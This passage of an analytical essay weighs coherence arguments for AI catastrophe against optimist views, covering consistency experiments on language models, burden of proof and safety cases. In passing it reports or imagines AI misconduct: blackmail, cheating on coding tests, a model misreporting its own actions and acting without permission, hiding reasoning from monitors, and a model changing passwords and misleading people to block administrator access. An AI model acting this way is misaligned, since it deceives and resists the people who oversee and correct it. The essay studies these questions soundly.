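These results let pessimists argue for danger without relying on the coherence theorems. If an AI plans, has open-ended aims and could get decisive power without giving up much, it has a reason to take that power whether or not its preferences are complete. Thornley's objection doesn't apply to this argument, so a sceptic has to answer it separately.

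A sceptic can attack the step from possible goals to the goals that training produces. Every power-seeking theorem discussed here counts or samples goals, and none contains a premise about which goals gradient descent tends to produce. Pessimists who rely on these theorems therefore need to provide evidence that training tends to give networks open-ended aims about outcomes, and that developers can't readily steer training away from such aims.

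Optimists can no longer treat a lack of coherence alone as a reason to expect safety. If they say that a network able to run a company for a year would still be a bundle of heuristics, they have to explain why the bundle would not include planning, or why its plans would stay within the task. The explanation doesn't have to be a formal theory, and Yudkowsky can't fairly demand one that passes all three tests when expected utility theory doesn't pass them either. Expected utility theory implies a lot about danger, but only for a system already shown to resemble a maximizer with a particular kind of goal.

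## Reading the evidence from current models

Since 2023, several groups have tested how closely language models resemble maximizers by offering them choices and checking whether any utility function fits their answers. These results matter here only if today's models are evidence about the AI that pessimists fear, and some pessimists deny that they are.

### Whether today's models are the right thing to study

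Thane Ruthenis (2023), in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, accepts most of what optimists say about language models. He agrees that they react with something like learned reflexes, that they contain no hidden planner, and that engineers could make them a thousand times larger without creating one. But he concludes that the argument for doom was about a different kind of system, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI as broadly capable as a person. The only general intelligences we can study are human beings, who deceive each other, plot, and fight viciously over small differences in values. Ruthenis thinks that if a language model can't plot, that shows only that it isn't an AGI.

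He points out that nobody would study the hand-written opponents in an old video game to learn how a language model works, although people call both AI. He thinks the same limits keep language models safe and keep them from founding new sciences, and that the leading companies are trying to remove those limits. He worries that an engineer will correctly decide that present models are safe, change the design to get past some limitation, and go on believing that the result is safe. Here an optimist makes the mistake Turner complained of, keeping a belief after losing the reason for it.

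In the discussion under the post, Ruthenis applied his doubts to both sides. He wrote that nobody can say whether shard theory or the classical picture of agents will describe AGI until researchers have studied an actual AGI or have a formal theory of how one thinks. He thought the two sides had about equal evidence, since each relies on a comparison that may not hold and on an ambitious theory that nobody has made rigorous. The post itself is less even-handed, because it puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that systems like language models can become AGI.

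One of shard theory's developers replied that we could generalize from humans in another way, since most people care about others and don't try to destroy the world. An analogy supports a prediction only if the two things share the mechanism that produces the result. An analogue computer can simulate a spring because similar equations govern both. Shard theory at least proposes a learning mechanism that brains and networks might share, whereas Ruthenis hadn't said what would give a future AI the human capacity for scheming. The developer still put the chance of a huge catastrophe at 5–15%, but expected the danger to come from programs that people build around a model to make it act as an agent, rather than from secret plans inside the network. The developer thought these two dangers called for very different precautions.

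Another reader pointed out that many researchers who studied small image-recognition networks around 2010 correctly believed that similar methods would go much further. Ruthenis answered that his title says "nearly" because we can learn from weak systems how training works and how to examine a network, but he maintained that we can't learn from them which algorithms a general intelligence will run. He also admitted that he might have been too drawn to a provocative title.

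This concedes more than he seems to think. The coherence argument is about how training and competition remove waste, and nothing in it is specific to AGI. A program that plays Go or writes short pieces of code also does worse if it makes circular choices. If training pushes capable systems towards consistency, we should already see some consistency in language models, and if we don't, the argument is weaker.

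### How much a well-behaved model shows

A third commenter thought the right question was how much dangerous goal-seeking a system needs to reach a given level of ability. People can steer current language models quite easily, but it could have turned out otherwise. A system might have had to be as goal-directed as a chimpanzee to be as useful as these models, and people would have had to bribe it with treats. Or a model that summarizes novels might have come to love summarizing and manipulated its users into sending it more novels.

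The commenter counted this as "1.5:1 or 2:1" evidence that AI can greatly speed up science without dangerous goals, meaning that the evidence is 1.5 to 2 times as likely if that is possible as if it isn't. The commenter also considered AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, slightly bad news, and GPT-2, an early language model, slightly good news.

Ruthenis replied with a story about a tribe that adopts a puppy from a technologically advanced city nearby. The puppy grows up loyal, and the tribe concludes that the city's rulers must be friendly too, while the city's dictator is already ordering troops to clear the tribe's land. The commenter answered that language models, unlike puppies, do impressive intellectual work and are still steerable. The commenter seems right, because how much we can learn about one system from another depends on how similar they are, and similarity is a matter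 of degree. A ratio of 2:1 is also modest enough that someone who was already worried could accept it and still be worried.

Several readers discussed whether later models, like present ones, might be limited in how much they can plan without writing. A language model writes one token (roughly a word) at a time, and each token takes one pass through the network. One commenter gave about a 15% chance that AI will be able to automate research while still unable to do serious planning in a single pass. Such an AI would have to write its plans down, where people could read them. Another commenter thought the chance was much higher, because the designs that are most efficient to train can't do much in one pass. A third was less hopeful about relying on the written plans, because a model that developers reward partly for its written reasoning may learn to leave out whatever would lower its score.

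Ruthenis had a hunch that some new design would become AGI before models that reason in writing did, because those models would need too much computing power. He based this partly on the failures of AutoGPT, an early program that ran a language model in a loop. Developers have since built models that reason at length in writing, so researchers can now examine some of the systems he and his readers were speculating about.

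### A theory that can only fail late

When a reader asked what would change his mind, Ruthenis described a test. Someone asks an AI to write analytical software, and partway through, the AI runs into a mathematical problem that nobody has solved. To pass, it has to identify the problem instead of substituting a method that doesn't apply. It then has to break the problem into parts, build new theory in layers, and deliver software about as good as a human programmer would have written. AI would have to do this routinely and in most fields. The system would also have to be built much like present models and keep the properties that make them safe.

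The reader objected that very few people could pass such a test without help, and argued that since Ruthenis treats humans as proof that general intelligence exists, his theory should also have implications for everyday thinking, and perhaps for what brain scans would show. Ruthenis agreed that something like this might work but didn't know how to set it up. He said he wasn't happy that he could offer only such demanding tests.

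Models have come much closer to passing since 2023, but most of what they might do would fit his view. On that view, models that stay harmless and limited aren't AGI, and models that become capable and dangerous are what he warned about. Only a broadly capable system that is still harmless would count against him, so his theory can be refuted only by building the kind of machine he thinks would kill us. This serious practical difficulty doesn't make the theory false, but it does make it hard to see how anyone could justifiably be very confident in it by now.

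Barnett and colleagues similarly complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory of deep learning is "functionally unfalsifiable" because it makes predictions only about future superintelligence and none about earlier systems. Barnett and his two colleagues founded the AI company Mechanize, whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so the three have an interest in the answer.

The complaint applies more to Ruthenis than to its targets, Yudkowsky and Soares, who do cite current models. The online companion to their book lists six kinds of incident, including Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail, Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheating on coding tasks, and Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". They say we should expect such incidents if training gives models alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that everything on the list is human behaviour, that most chatbot conversations contain nothing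 like it, and that human drives would explain the list better.

A model that repeats Hitler's opinions is poor evidence of an alien mind. But human behaviour ranges from baking for neighbours to committing massacres, so a theory of human drives, like a theory of alien ones, can explain nearly any behaviour after the fact. Human drives would also not be very reassuring in a system more powerful than any human.

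Yudkowsky and Soares also discount friendly behaviour, because developers trained the models until they sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that we could explain away anyone's kindness this way. A coworker who brings in homemade cookies might be planning to poison the office, but we don't believe it without specific evidence. However, we know a great deal about coworkers apart from their cookies, and much less about what goes on inside a model. Still, if friendly talk proves little because training rewarded it, then by the same reasoning cheating on a coding task proves little about alien drives if training rewarded passing the tests.

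Barnett and colleagues think the pessimists' theory most naturally predicts that we would catch AIs plotting to kill everyone, and we rarely if ever do. This test is unfair because a weak AI would gain little from a plot that was sure to fail. Their better evidence is that OpenAI made its models much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them, noticing problems and fixing them. They say Yudkowsky and Soares did not predict that models this capable would be so easy to make friendly. If so, the optimists deserve some credit, though the result concerns models that people can still correct.

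### Testing whether a model's answers fit together

Consistency is easier to measure than friendliness because nobody has to decide what a good answer would be. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes three ways to measure consistency in language models. Andrews, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, surveys existing experiments and runs no new ones. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires preferences over every possible lottery, which no experimenter can collect, so Andrews uses theorems that apply to a finite list of answers. Each theorem gives a condition that the answers meet if and only if some set of probabilities, some utility function, or some combination of the two fits them.

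The simplest test checks whether a model's probabilities are consistent. Suppose a model assigns a 60% chance to rain tomorrow and a 55% chance to no rain. If it bets accordingly, it will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and 55 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. It will spend $1.15 and get back $1, whatever the weather. This sure loss is called a Dutch book, and anyone who bets on inconsistent probabilities risks one. Andrews would score a model by the largest loss someone could guarantee per dollar at stake, which here is 7.5 cents because the two tickets put two dollars at stake.

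Models often fail tests of this kind. As Andrews reports, Paleka and colleagues (2025) asked models for forecasts of logically related events, such as an event and its opposite, and measured how much an adversary could gain from the contradictions. They found substantial inconsistency even in models that reasoned at length before answering. The more consistent models also forecast more accurately. Chadwick and colleagues (2025) showed that both the bets and the money pumps can be constructed, so models can lose in the way the coherence argument says incoherent agents do.

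A second test concerns preferences. Suppose a model has $10 to spend on each of two days.

| | Price of an apple | Price of a loaf | What it buys | Cost of the other day's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $1 | $2 | 2 apples, 4 loaves | $8 |
| Tuesday | $2 | $1 | 4 apples, 2 loaves | $8 |

On each day, the model could have bought the other day's basket and had $2 left, so its Monday purchase suggests that it prefers Monday's basket and its Tuesday purchase suggests the opposite. No utility function that values more of each good fits both purchases. Economists score this inconsistency by how much they have to shrink the budgets to remove the contradiction. Here they have to shrink them by a fifth, which gives a score of 0.8, where 1 is perfect consistency.

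Chen and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 tasks of this kind about risk, time, sharing with others, and food. Its average score was above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than people score in comparable experiments. Each task involved only two goods and a fairly small number of budgets. Andrews considers this a limitation because richer problems would give a model more chances to contradict itself.

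Yudkowsky could say that his theory predicts this result, but it comes from GPT-3.5, an early and rather weak model that hardly anyone considered dangerous. If GPT-3.5 is more consistent than people are, then this kind of consistency can't be what makes a system able to take over the world. The test also can't distinguish a system that maximizes utility from one that follows a rule of thumb. A shopper who always spends half the money on each of two goods, without thinking about what they are for, gets a perfect score because those choices maximize some utility function. An optimist could therefore have predicted the high score too.

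### The prediction Yudkowsky made to Ngo

Andrews's third test concerns probabilities and preferences together, and it comes close to the one definite prediction that Yudkowsky offered Ngo in 2021. Yudkowsky said that a capable network would tend to roughly multiply values by probabilities when dividing its resources. We can test this prediction by having a model divide a budget between tickets that pay out in different futures.

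Suppose each ticket pays a dollar, and a model gets two offers about tomorrow's weather.

| | Price of a rain ticket | Price of a dry ticket | What it buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| First offer | 60 cents | 30 cents | 4 rain, 2 dry |
| Second offer | 50 cents | 50 cents | 2 rain, 3 dry |

In the first case the model buys more rain tickets although they cost twice as much. If an extra dollar is worth no more to it when it is richer, it must assign rain at least twice the probability of a dry day. In the second case the prices are equal and it buys more dry tickets, so it must assign rain no higher a probability than a dry day. No single probability of rain fits both purchases. Yet the same choices pass the shopping test, since the model could not have afforded the first set of tickets at the second set of prices. The economists Federico Echenique and Kota Saito proved a theorem that identifies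 exactly which sets of purchases fit one probability estimate and one utility function in which an extra dollar is worth no more as the agent gets richer.

Andrews has found no published test of this kind on a language model. The nearest results count somewhat against Yudkowsky. Yamin and colleagues (2026) asked models for probabilities, had them make decisions, and found that the probabilities did not fully account for the decisions. The mismatch might come from how models report probabilities rather than how they decide, but then we can't take their stated probabilities as the weights Yudkowsky had in mind.

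Tak and colleagues (2026) found that models avoid bets with unknown odds, as many people do. Someone might rather bet on a bag that holds equal numbers of red and black balls than on a bag with an unknown mixture of the two, whichever colour wins. Choosing the first bag when red wins suggests that they think the second is less than half red, but choosing it when black wins suggests the opposite, so no single set of probabilities fits both choices. Andrews adds that some people would want an AI to be cautious in this way when it doesn't know the odds, so a departure from expected utility isn't always a defect that developers will want to fix.

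Yudkowsky qualified his prediction with "tend to" and "roughly", and he may not have meant these models. The evidence so far neither confirms nor refutes it.

### Whether models become more consistent

Pessimists care more about whether models become more consistent as they improve than about how consistent they are now. Several results that Andrews collects suggest that they do become more consistent. Hagendorff and colleagues (2023) found that later generations of models departed less from rational choice than earlier ones. Tak and colleagues tested models against the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and found widespread violations, but models that reasoned more before answering violated the axioms much less.

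In the best-known claim of this sort, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues reported in 2025 that models develop more coherent values as they get larger. The largest models mostly satisfied the expected-utility axioms. Some of the goals that fitted their choices were unappealing, though no one had deliberately trained them in. If this result holds up, it is the one pessimists should most want, because it connects scale, consistency and unintended goals in a single set of experiments.

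The original finding may not hold up. Ajayi and colleagues (2026) stress-tested models' preferences further and found substantial incoherence, and Andrews considers the strength of the original finding contested. Part of the difficulty is eliciting a preference at all, since a model may answer differently if the experimenter rewords the question or changes the word order. If the experimenter forces a model to choose between two options, the choice will also be recorded as a preference even if the model has none, which can hide the preferential gaps that Thornley described.

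The experimenter also has to choose what role the model plays. Andrews recommends giving it a fixed role for each set of questions, such as a weather forecaster, because it isn't clear that answers given in different roles ought to agree. This is sensible for building a good forecaster, but a test that holds the context fixed can't test the optimists' claim that a model's tendencies depend on context. The pessimists' argument requires an AI whose aims stay the same when its role changes. Wen (2025) found that telling a model to be an economist or a biotechnology expert made its purchases substantially less consistent.

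Some evidence also suggests what causes consistency. Chandak and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models to predict events. The training rewarded accuracy, not consistency, but the models' forecasts still contradicted each other less afterwards. This is a small example of the pressure that the Arbital article described, in which training removes waste without being designed to. Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained models on the answers of a program that applied the laws of probability correctly, and the improvement carried over to tasks outside the training. So consistency can spread at least a little beyond the tasks that rewarded it, as Yudkowsky told Ngo it would.

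Both experiments, however, were about beliefs. Contradictory beliefs usually make forecasts worse, so rewarding accuracy tends to remove them. Nothing comparable forces a model to place a consistent value on staying switched on. To support the pessimists' case, someone would have to show that training on ordinary tasks also makes preferences like this one more consistent.

Neither side wrote down forecasts for these particular experiments. The table gives what each theory would most naturally have led its supporters to expect.

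| Finding | Expected-utility pessimists | Heuristic-agent optimists |
|---|---|---|
| Later models, and models that reason longer, are more consistent | Expected | Unexpected if networks stay bundles of heuristics; expected if, as Turner thinks, the heuristics can merge |
| Contradictions remain even in models that reason at length | Allowed, since the models may not be capable enough yet | Expected |
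| A change of role makes choices less consistent | Unexpected in a system with settled goals | Expected |
| Training for accurate forecasts also reduces contradictions | Expected | Allowed, since training strengthens whatever improves the score |
| Stated probabilities don't fully explain choices | Unexpected in a very capable system | Expected |

The present state of the models best supports the optimists, but the direction of change best supports the pessimists and is awkward for anyone who expects networks to remain bundles of heuristics. The result in the first row has another possible explanation, however. Language models learn from text that includes a great deal of economics and statistics, so a better model may simply be better at recognizing a textbook problem and giving the textbook answer. That would make it more consistent in experiments without giving it settled aims elsewhere.

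Even perfect scores on all three tests wouldn't show that a model was dangerous or safe. Andrews stresses that a model could satisfy every axiom while its probabilities and its utility function were both terrible. The pessimists' argument depends on the model having a simple utility function about the state of the world, but the tests can show only that some utility function fits.

### Whether anyone can measure a goal

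MacDermott and colleagues try to measure how strongly a system is directed towards a goal by how well we can predict its decisions if we assume it is trying to achieve that goal. A mouse that wanders through a grid at random scores zero for the goal of reaching cheese, and one that always takes the single best route gets the highest score.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no such measure can be objective. If the grid contains no cheese, every path is equally good, and a mouse that wants cheese looks the same as one that doesn't care. If a black hole replaces the cheese and the mouse falls in whichever way it goes, an observer can't tell random movement from perfect pursuit. MacDermott and colleagues prove that their measure scores zero for any goal a system can't affect, which deals with some of these cases. Rajcic and Søgaard reply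 that zero is then the highest score anything could get, so it doesn't show that the mouse lacks the goal.

They also raise a harder problem about how finely to describe a goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and a tennis player may want to win or to win by a wide margin. The same behaviour fits all of these goals until a situation makes them conflict. Adding a second mouse makes the problem harder. If one mouse moves away from the cheese, it may have a poor sense of smell, or it may be trying to mislead the other. To decide, we have to model what each mouse believes about the other's beliefs, and the calculation soon becomes too large to carry out.

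Looking inside the system doesn't avoid the problem. Xu and Rivera trained a program to recognize goal-directedness from a network's internal activity, but they first had to decide which of two kinds of training produces goal-directed networks and which doesn't. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a goal-directedness score describes only how well a formal model of an agent fits the system.

That may be true, but a good fit can still be important. Their own example is a language model that tries to stop people from getting administrator access to the computer that holds its weights. Suppose we assume it wants to keep people out, and can then predict in advance that it will change a password, disable an account and mislead the person who asks about it. The observer chose which goal to test, but that choice doesn't make the predictions come true. Whether the model really wants anything is then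 mostly of philosophical interest, because the person is locked out either way.

The argument does count against careless claims on both sides. A pessimist who picks the goal after seeing the behaviour will always find one that fits, as Shah showed with utility functions. An optimist who reports that models have no goals of their own is also reporting a measurement, and needs to say which goals the test looked for and in what situations. In the maze experiments, for instance, researchers couldn't tell whether the mouse was seeking the cheese or the corner until the cheese was moved.

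## Weighing the two kinds of argument and assigning the burden

Experiments on language models have neither confirmed nor refuted the claim that advanced AI will resemble an expected-utility maximizer. Anyone estimating the danger now has to decide how much weight to give a formal argument that might not apply, and how much an informal account of training should count against it. Probability theory helps with both decisions, but it helps less with assigning the burden of proof, because people use several conflicting rules for that.

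### A number that depends on an argument

Suppose a scientific report puts the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the claim that the argument is sound, the probability we want is

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A).

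Here P(X | A) is the probability of X if A is true, and ¬A means that A is false. Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being seriously flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if the argument is flawed. P(X) is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

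Ord and colleagues were concerned with tiny risks, such as a particle accelerator destroying the Earth. They add that the effect is symmetrical, so doubt about an argument for an extremely high probability should lower the estimate. Let A now be the claim that the maximizer model fits advanced AI well enough for the pessimists' conclusions to follow. Suppose a catastrophe is 95% likely if the model applies and 20% likely if it doesn't, since people might still misuse AI or its heuristics might still be dangerous. All the numbers in the table are invented.

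| P(A) | Part of the risk with a maximizer | Part of the risk without one | P(X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | 0.875 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475 | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 | 0.575 |
| 0.2 | 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19 | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 | 0.35 |

Moving from the first row to the last doesn't require finding an error in a proof. With these figures, someone who puts P(X) at 90% has to be at least 93% sure that the model applies. They could instead argue that a catastrophe is very likely even without a maximizer. If its probability in that case were 80% instead of 20%, P(X) would be 0.875 even with P(A) at only 0.5. But the coherence argument would then contribute little, and the 80% would need its own support.

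Confident optimists have the same problem. Suppose someone agrees that a maximizer would be 95% likely to cause a catastrophe, but puts the overall risk at 1%. Even if a catastrophe is impossible without a maximizer, that person has to be about 99% sure that the maximizer model doesn't apply. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives an extreme example of overconfidence about safety. In a talk about black holes at the Large Hadron Collider, a physicist spoke of a probability of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰, which was far smaller than the chance of a mistake in his reasoning.

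An undercutting objection lowers P(A), so it moves the estimate towards P(X | ¬A), which is 20% here. Doubt about the maximizer model can't lower the estimate below that. A sceptic who puts the risk at 2% also has to argue that the risk without a maximizer is lower than 20%.

### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues divide A into three conditions. The background theory has to be adequate (T), so does the model that someone derives from it (M), and the calculations have to be correct (C):

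P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C).

To find out whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, an astronomer might use Newton's mechanics as the theory. The model would contain the positions, speeds and masses of the asteroid and the planets, and the calculation would give the asteroid's path. Newton's mechanics isn't strictly true, and it fails for electrons in an atom, but it is adequate for asteroids. A standard of adequacy rather than strict truth suits the pessimists, who never needed AI to satisfy every axiom of expected-utility theory exactly.

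In the coherence argument, the proofs belong under C. If we assign invented probabilities of 0.99 to C, 0.8 to T and 0.6 to M, then P(A) is about 0.48 and P(X) is about 0.56. Removing all doubt about the proofs would raise P(X) by less than half a percentage point, whereas evidence that raised M to 0.9 would bring P(X) to about 0.73. A pessimist therefore gains much more from evidence about trained systems than from another theorem about ideal agents.

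Pessimists sometimes reply that no single argument matters much, because several lines of reasoning lead to the same conclusion. This can be a good defence. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano used it when critics feared that the Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole that could destroy the Earth. They gave a series of arguments, each meant to hold if the previous one failed. They argued first that any such black hole would evaporate at once. If it didn't, it would be dangerous only if it quickly lost its electric charge, which physics suggests it couldn't do. If it could, either it would take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will naturally last, or cosmic rays would already have made similar black holes, which would have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

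But extra arguments help only if they don't all fail together. Suppose two arguments each have a 50% chance of being sound, and either one, if sound, makes a catastrophe 95% likely. If they are independent, the chance that at least one is sound is 75%, and P(X) is about 0.76. If both depend entirely on the same doubtful assumption, that chance is still 50%, and P(X) stays at 0.575. Several of the pessimists' arguments share the assumption that we can predict an AI's goals by counting possible goals. The argument that companies will pay for goal-directed AI doesn't share it, but it also doesn't address whether the goals will be bad.

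### How much an informal account should count

An informal account of training can be evidence about A. Its weight depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely we would be to have that evidence if the maximizer model didn't apply than if it did.

Suppose P(A) starts at 0.5, and the optimists produce evidence that is three times as likely if the model doesn't apply. The odds against the model applying become 3 to 1, so P(A) falls to 0.25 and P(X) falls from 0.575 to about 0.39. Now suppose they produce only a plausible story about heuristics, which someone had a 90% chance of coming up with if the model didn't apply and an 80% chance if it did. P(A) then falls only to 0.47, and P(X) to about 0.55.

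The story of the baby and the juice is closer to the second case. Turner thinks a bundle of shards could turn into something like a maximizer, so a story about how shards form would be nearly as believable if advanced AI turned out to be a maximizer.

An account gains weight by making definite predictions, such as Turner's correct prediction that straight-line distance to the cheese would affect the mouse's behavior in the maze. If that result had a 60% chance of occurring if the network was a bundle of heuristics and a 20% chance if it was a maximizer, the likelihood ratio would be 3 in favor of the heuristics account.

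A fair count has to include the theory's failures, such as the mouse's unexpected behaviour far from the top-right corner. If the theory had given that behaviour a 40% chance and the maximizer model had given it 60%, the ratio for the two results together would drop from 3 to 2. But the theory doesn't specify these chances, and if it is too vague for failures to count against it, its successes can't count for much in its favour.

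The result also concerns mazes, whereas A concerns advanced AI. Suppose a small maze-solving network has only a one-in-four chance of being informative about advanced AI, and that if it is not, the result has a 40% chance whether or not the model applies. The ratio then shrinks from 3 to about 1.3, and P(X) falls only from 0.575 to about 0.53.

Successful interventions also add weight to an argument. A causal account implies what will happen when someone changes one of the causes, and the experimenter chooses the change. When Mini and colleagues altered a few numbers inside the maze network and the mouse changed course, they learned more than they could have by watching it. Even so, an intervention supports only the part of the account that it tests. The American designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics well and predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. The bomb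 yielded 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7 that supplied most of the energy. Similarly, the optimists could be right about every heuristic they describe and still have left out whatever makes a capable AI plan and reflect.

An account also deserves less weight if its supporters fitted it to the facts afterwards. Ord and colleagues warn of expectation bias, in which people who build a model with a preferred answer in mind tend to arrive at that answer. They suggest that advocates of a technology will tend to find it safe and protesters to find it dangerous. Their remedies include having other people repeat the work independently, and having one team assess the risk while another tries to demonstrate it. It also helps to write down a prediction before the experiment, as Turner did about systems that seek reward.

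The account doesn't have to be mathematical. In the nineteenth century the physicist Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. Some geologists thought that rocks and fossils needed more time, though they couldn't match his mathematics. They were right, and the Earth is much older than he calculated. Ord and colleagues blame Kelvin's ignorance of radioactivity, which heats the Earth from within. But before physicists discovered radioactivity, his former assistant John Perry had found another weak premise, that heat moves through the deep Earth no more easily than through surface rock. Kelvin's calculation was correct but his model of the Earth was inadequate, and Perry could show this without knowing the Earth's true age.

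### Rules for placing the burden

Under the usual rule that whoever makes a claim must support it, both pessimists and optimists bear a burden of proof, while a sceptic need only identify the step that fails in an argument. The rule doesn't settle how much support is enough.

A second rule puts more of the burden on whoever is more confident, but people can't apply it until they agree on a starting probability of doom. Someone who starts at even odds needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9 to reach 90%, and evidence with a ratio of 99 in the other direction to reach 1%, so the optimist at 1% bears more of the burden than the pessimist at 90%. If the starting point is 1%, the pessimist bears the burden, because staying at 1% takes no evidence and reaching 90% takes a ratio of 891.

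A third rule puts the burden on whoever departs from the default, so it depends on what the default is. One defender of the pessimists compared AI to the surface of the farthest Earth-sized planet in our galaxy. Nobody has seen it, but we can be very confident that its map wouldn't look like Earth's, because Earth's is one of an enormous number of possible maps. This holds even though planets don't get their continents at random. He thought that safe minds are similarly a very small region of the space of possible minds, so the burden falls on anyone who says that AI will be fine by default.

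His opponent answered that we know a few things about goals, such as that an AI with unbounded, large-scale goals has reason to gather resources, but that we don't understand goal-like behaviour nearly well enough to say that all but a tiny part of it leads to disaster. Saying so, he argued, requires assuming that goals are unbounded and about outcomes unless something makes them otherwise, which is the point in dispute. The opponent allowed that coherence arguments could justify this assumption, but said they had attracted a lot of criticism and no good replies. The defender accepted that this was a central disagreement but denied having made the assumption. If the opponent is right, the pessimist can't use the default to avoid defending the coherence argument, because the default depends on it.

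The comparison also depends on what counts as safe. If a safe AI must share human values in every detail, we can be as sure that an AI is unsafe as that a distant planet doesn't have the Earth's coastline. If it need only have limited aims and let people correct it, safety may be more like having oceans, which we can't rule out on a distant planet because many different maps have them. The defender himself was glad that the field was moving from burdens of proof towards better understanding.

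Some people start from experience with software instead. Large programs almost never work correctly the first time, and plans seldom go as intended. Someone who sees alignment this way, as Yudkowsky seems to, will expect failure before hearing any theorem. We have much better evidence for this default than we have about distant planets, but bugs are not usually catastrophes, because programmers find and fix them. To argue from bugs to extinction, a pessimist must also claim that an AI's first serious failure could leave nobody able to correct it, which depends on how powerful the AI will be and how well people will contain it.

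Other people start from the record of past technologies. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a 2026 Breakthrough Journal essay whose title uses the slang term for the probability of an AI catastrophe, is by two writers who have spent much of their careers disputing apocalyptic claims about the environment. They say they have no special knowledge of AI. In their experience, new risks usually turn out to resemble old ones more than people admit, so they think anyone who forecasts catastrophe should have to explain how it would happen and what assumptions are behind the numbers.

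Humanity's survival so far is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Ord and colleagues describe a flaw that Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found in the safety argument for an earlier particle accelerator. The argument relied partly on the fact that the Earth still exists, but anyone alive to examine the record would find that their planet had survived, even if most planets hadn't. The same problem applies to the fact that no technology has yet killed everyone. The record of smaller disasters is more informative because people survive to count them.

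Defaults also affect how much people should change their minds when an argument fails. Someone who thought catastrophe unlikely until the coherence argument persuaded them should lower their estimate a long way if it fails. Someone who always compared alignment to writing bug-free software can accept Thornley's objection and barely change their mind. The first person may see the case for doom as a series of steps that must all hold, so five steps with a 90% chance each leave only a 59% chance that the conclusion follows. The second may see many separate routes to disaster, where blocking one leaves the others open. Both can be reasoning properly from their starting points, but those starting points need support like any other premise.

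The fourth rule puts the burden on whoever imposes the risk, regardless of what people believe. An airline can't fly a new aircraft just because nobody has proved that it will crash. In aviation, nuclear power and similar industries, developers make a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

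The loss of the space shuttle Challenger shows what can happen when managers reverse this rule. The evening before its last launch, in January 1986, engineers led by Roger Boisjoly warned that cold weather might cause the rubber seals in the rocket boosters to fail. Boisjoly later testified that managers normally asked engineers to show that a launch was safe, but that night expected them to prove it wasn't. The engineers couldn't prove it, and the shuttle launched the next day, killing all seven people aboard.

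### Burdens in belief and in policy

A person thinking about AI doesn't have to reach a verdict, as a jury does. If the evidence is inconclusive, they can put the probability at 40% and wait for more. A burden of proof for beliefs is therefore little more than a duty to have reasons for the probability one gives. But a company either starts a training run or doesn't, so a rule about policy has to determine which side prevails when the evidence is inconclusive.

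High stakes affect which policy we should choose, but not how likely we should think the outcome is. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) uses the Challenger case to argue that the worse the possible outcome, the less evidence a warning needs before people take it seriously. Like people who warn of AI doom, the Challenger engineers had no large statistical trials to support their warning. When people can't avoid a choice because doing nothing is one of the options, they have to work with rough probabilities.

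The case for a delay depends on how much it would reduce the probability of catastrophe, so someone much less worried than MIRI can have a better reason to slow down. Suppose a six-month delay would lose us 1 unit of whatever we value, and a catastrophe would lose us 1,000. Someone who puts the risk at 20% and thinks the delay would reduce it to 19% expects the delay to prevent a loss of 10 units, and should favour it. Someone who puts the risk at 95% and thinks the delay would reduce it only to 94.95% expects to prevent a loss of half a unit, which is less than the delay itself would lose, and shouldn't favour it.

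One objection is that anyone could then stop anything by describing a terrible enough outcome. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a stranger demands money by promising an astronomically large reward. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the problem doesn't arise here because the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Ord and colleagues add that worries with no plausible mechanism cancel out, as when dropping a pencil might somehow destroy the world but not dropping it might too.

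Since the summer of 2026, OpenAI has accepted a version of the fourth rule for some of its own work. In August it announced that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold while staff used smaller runs to study the model's behaviour and check the safeguards. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such run on their most advanced models. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft, because models show new and complex behaviour at each level of capability. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the later use of a model by the company or its customers.

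At about the same time, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes a report that the model was less honest in tests than its predecessor about what it had done, and that it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. Nobody had to show that the model was a maximizer, or that releasing it would cause a disaster. In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed extending the principle to the whole industry, so that no developer would pass certain levels of capability without demonstrating that its safeguards are good enough.

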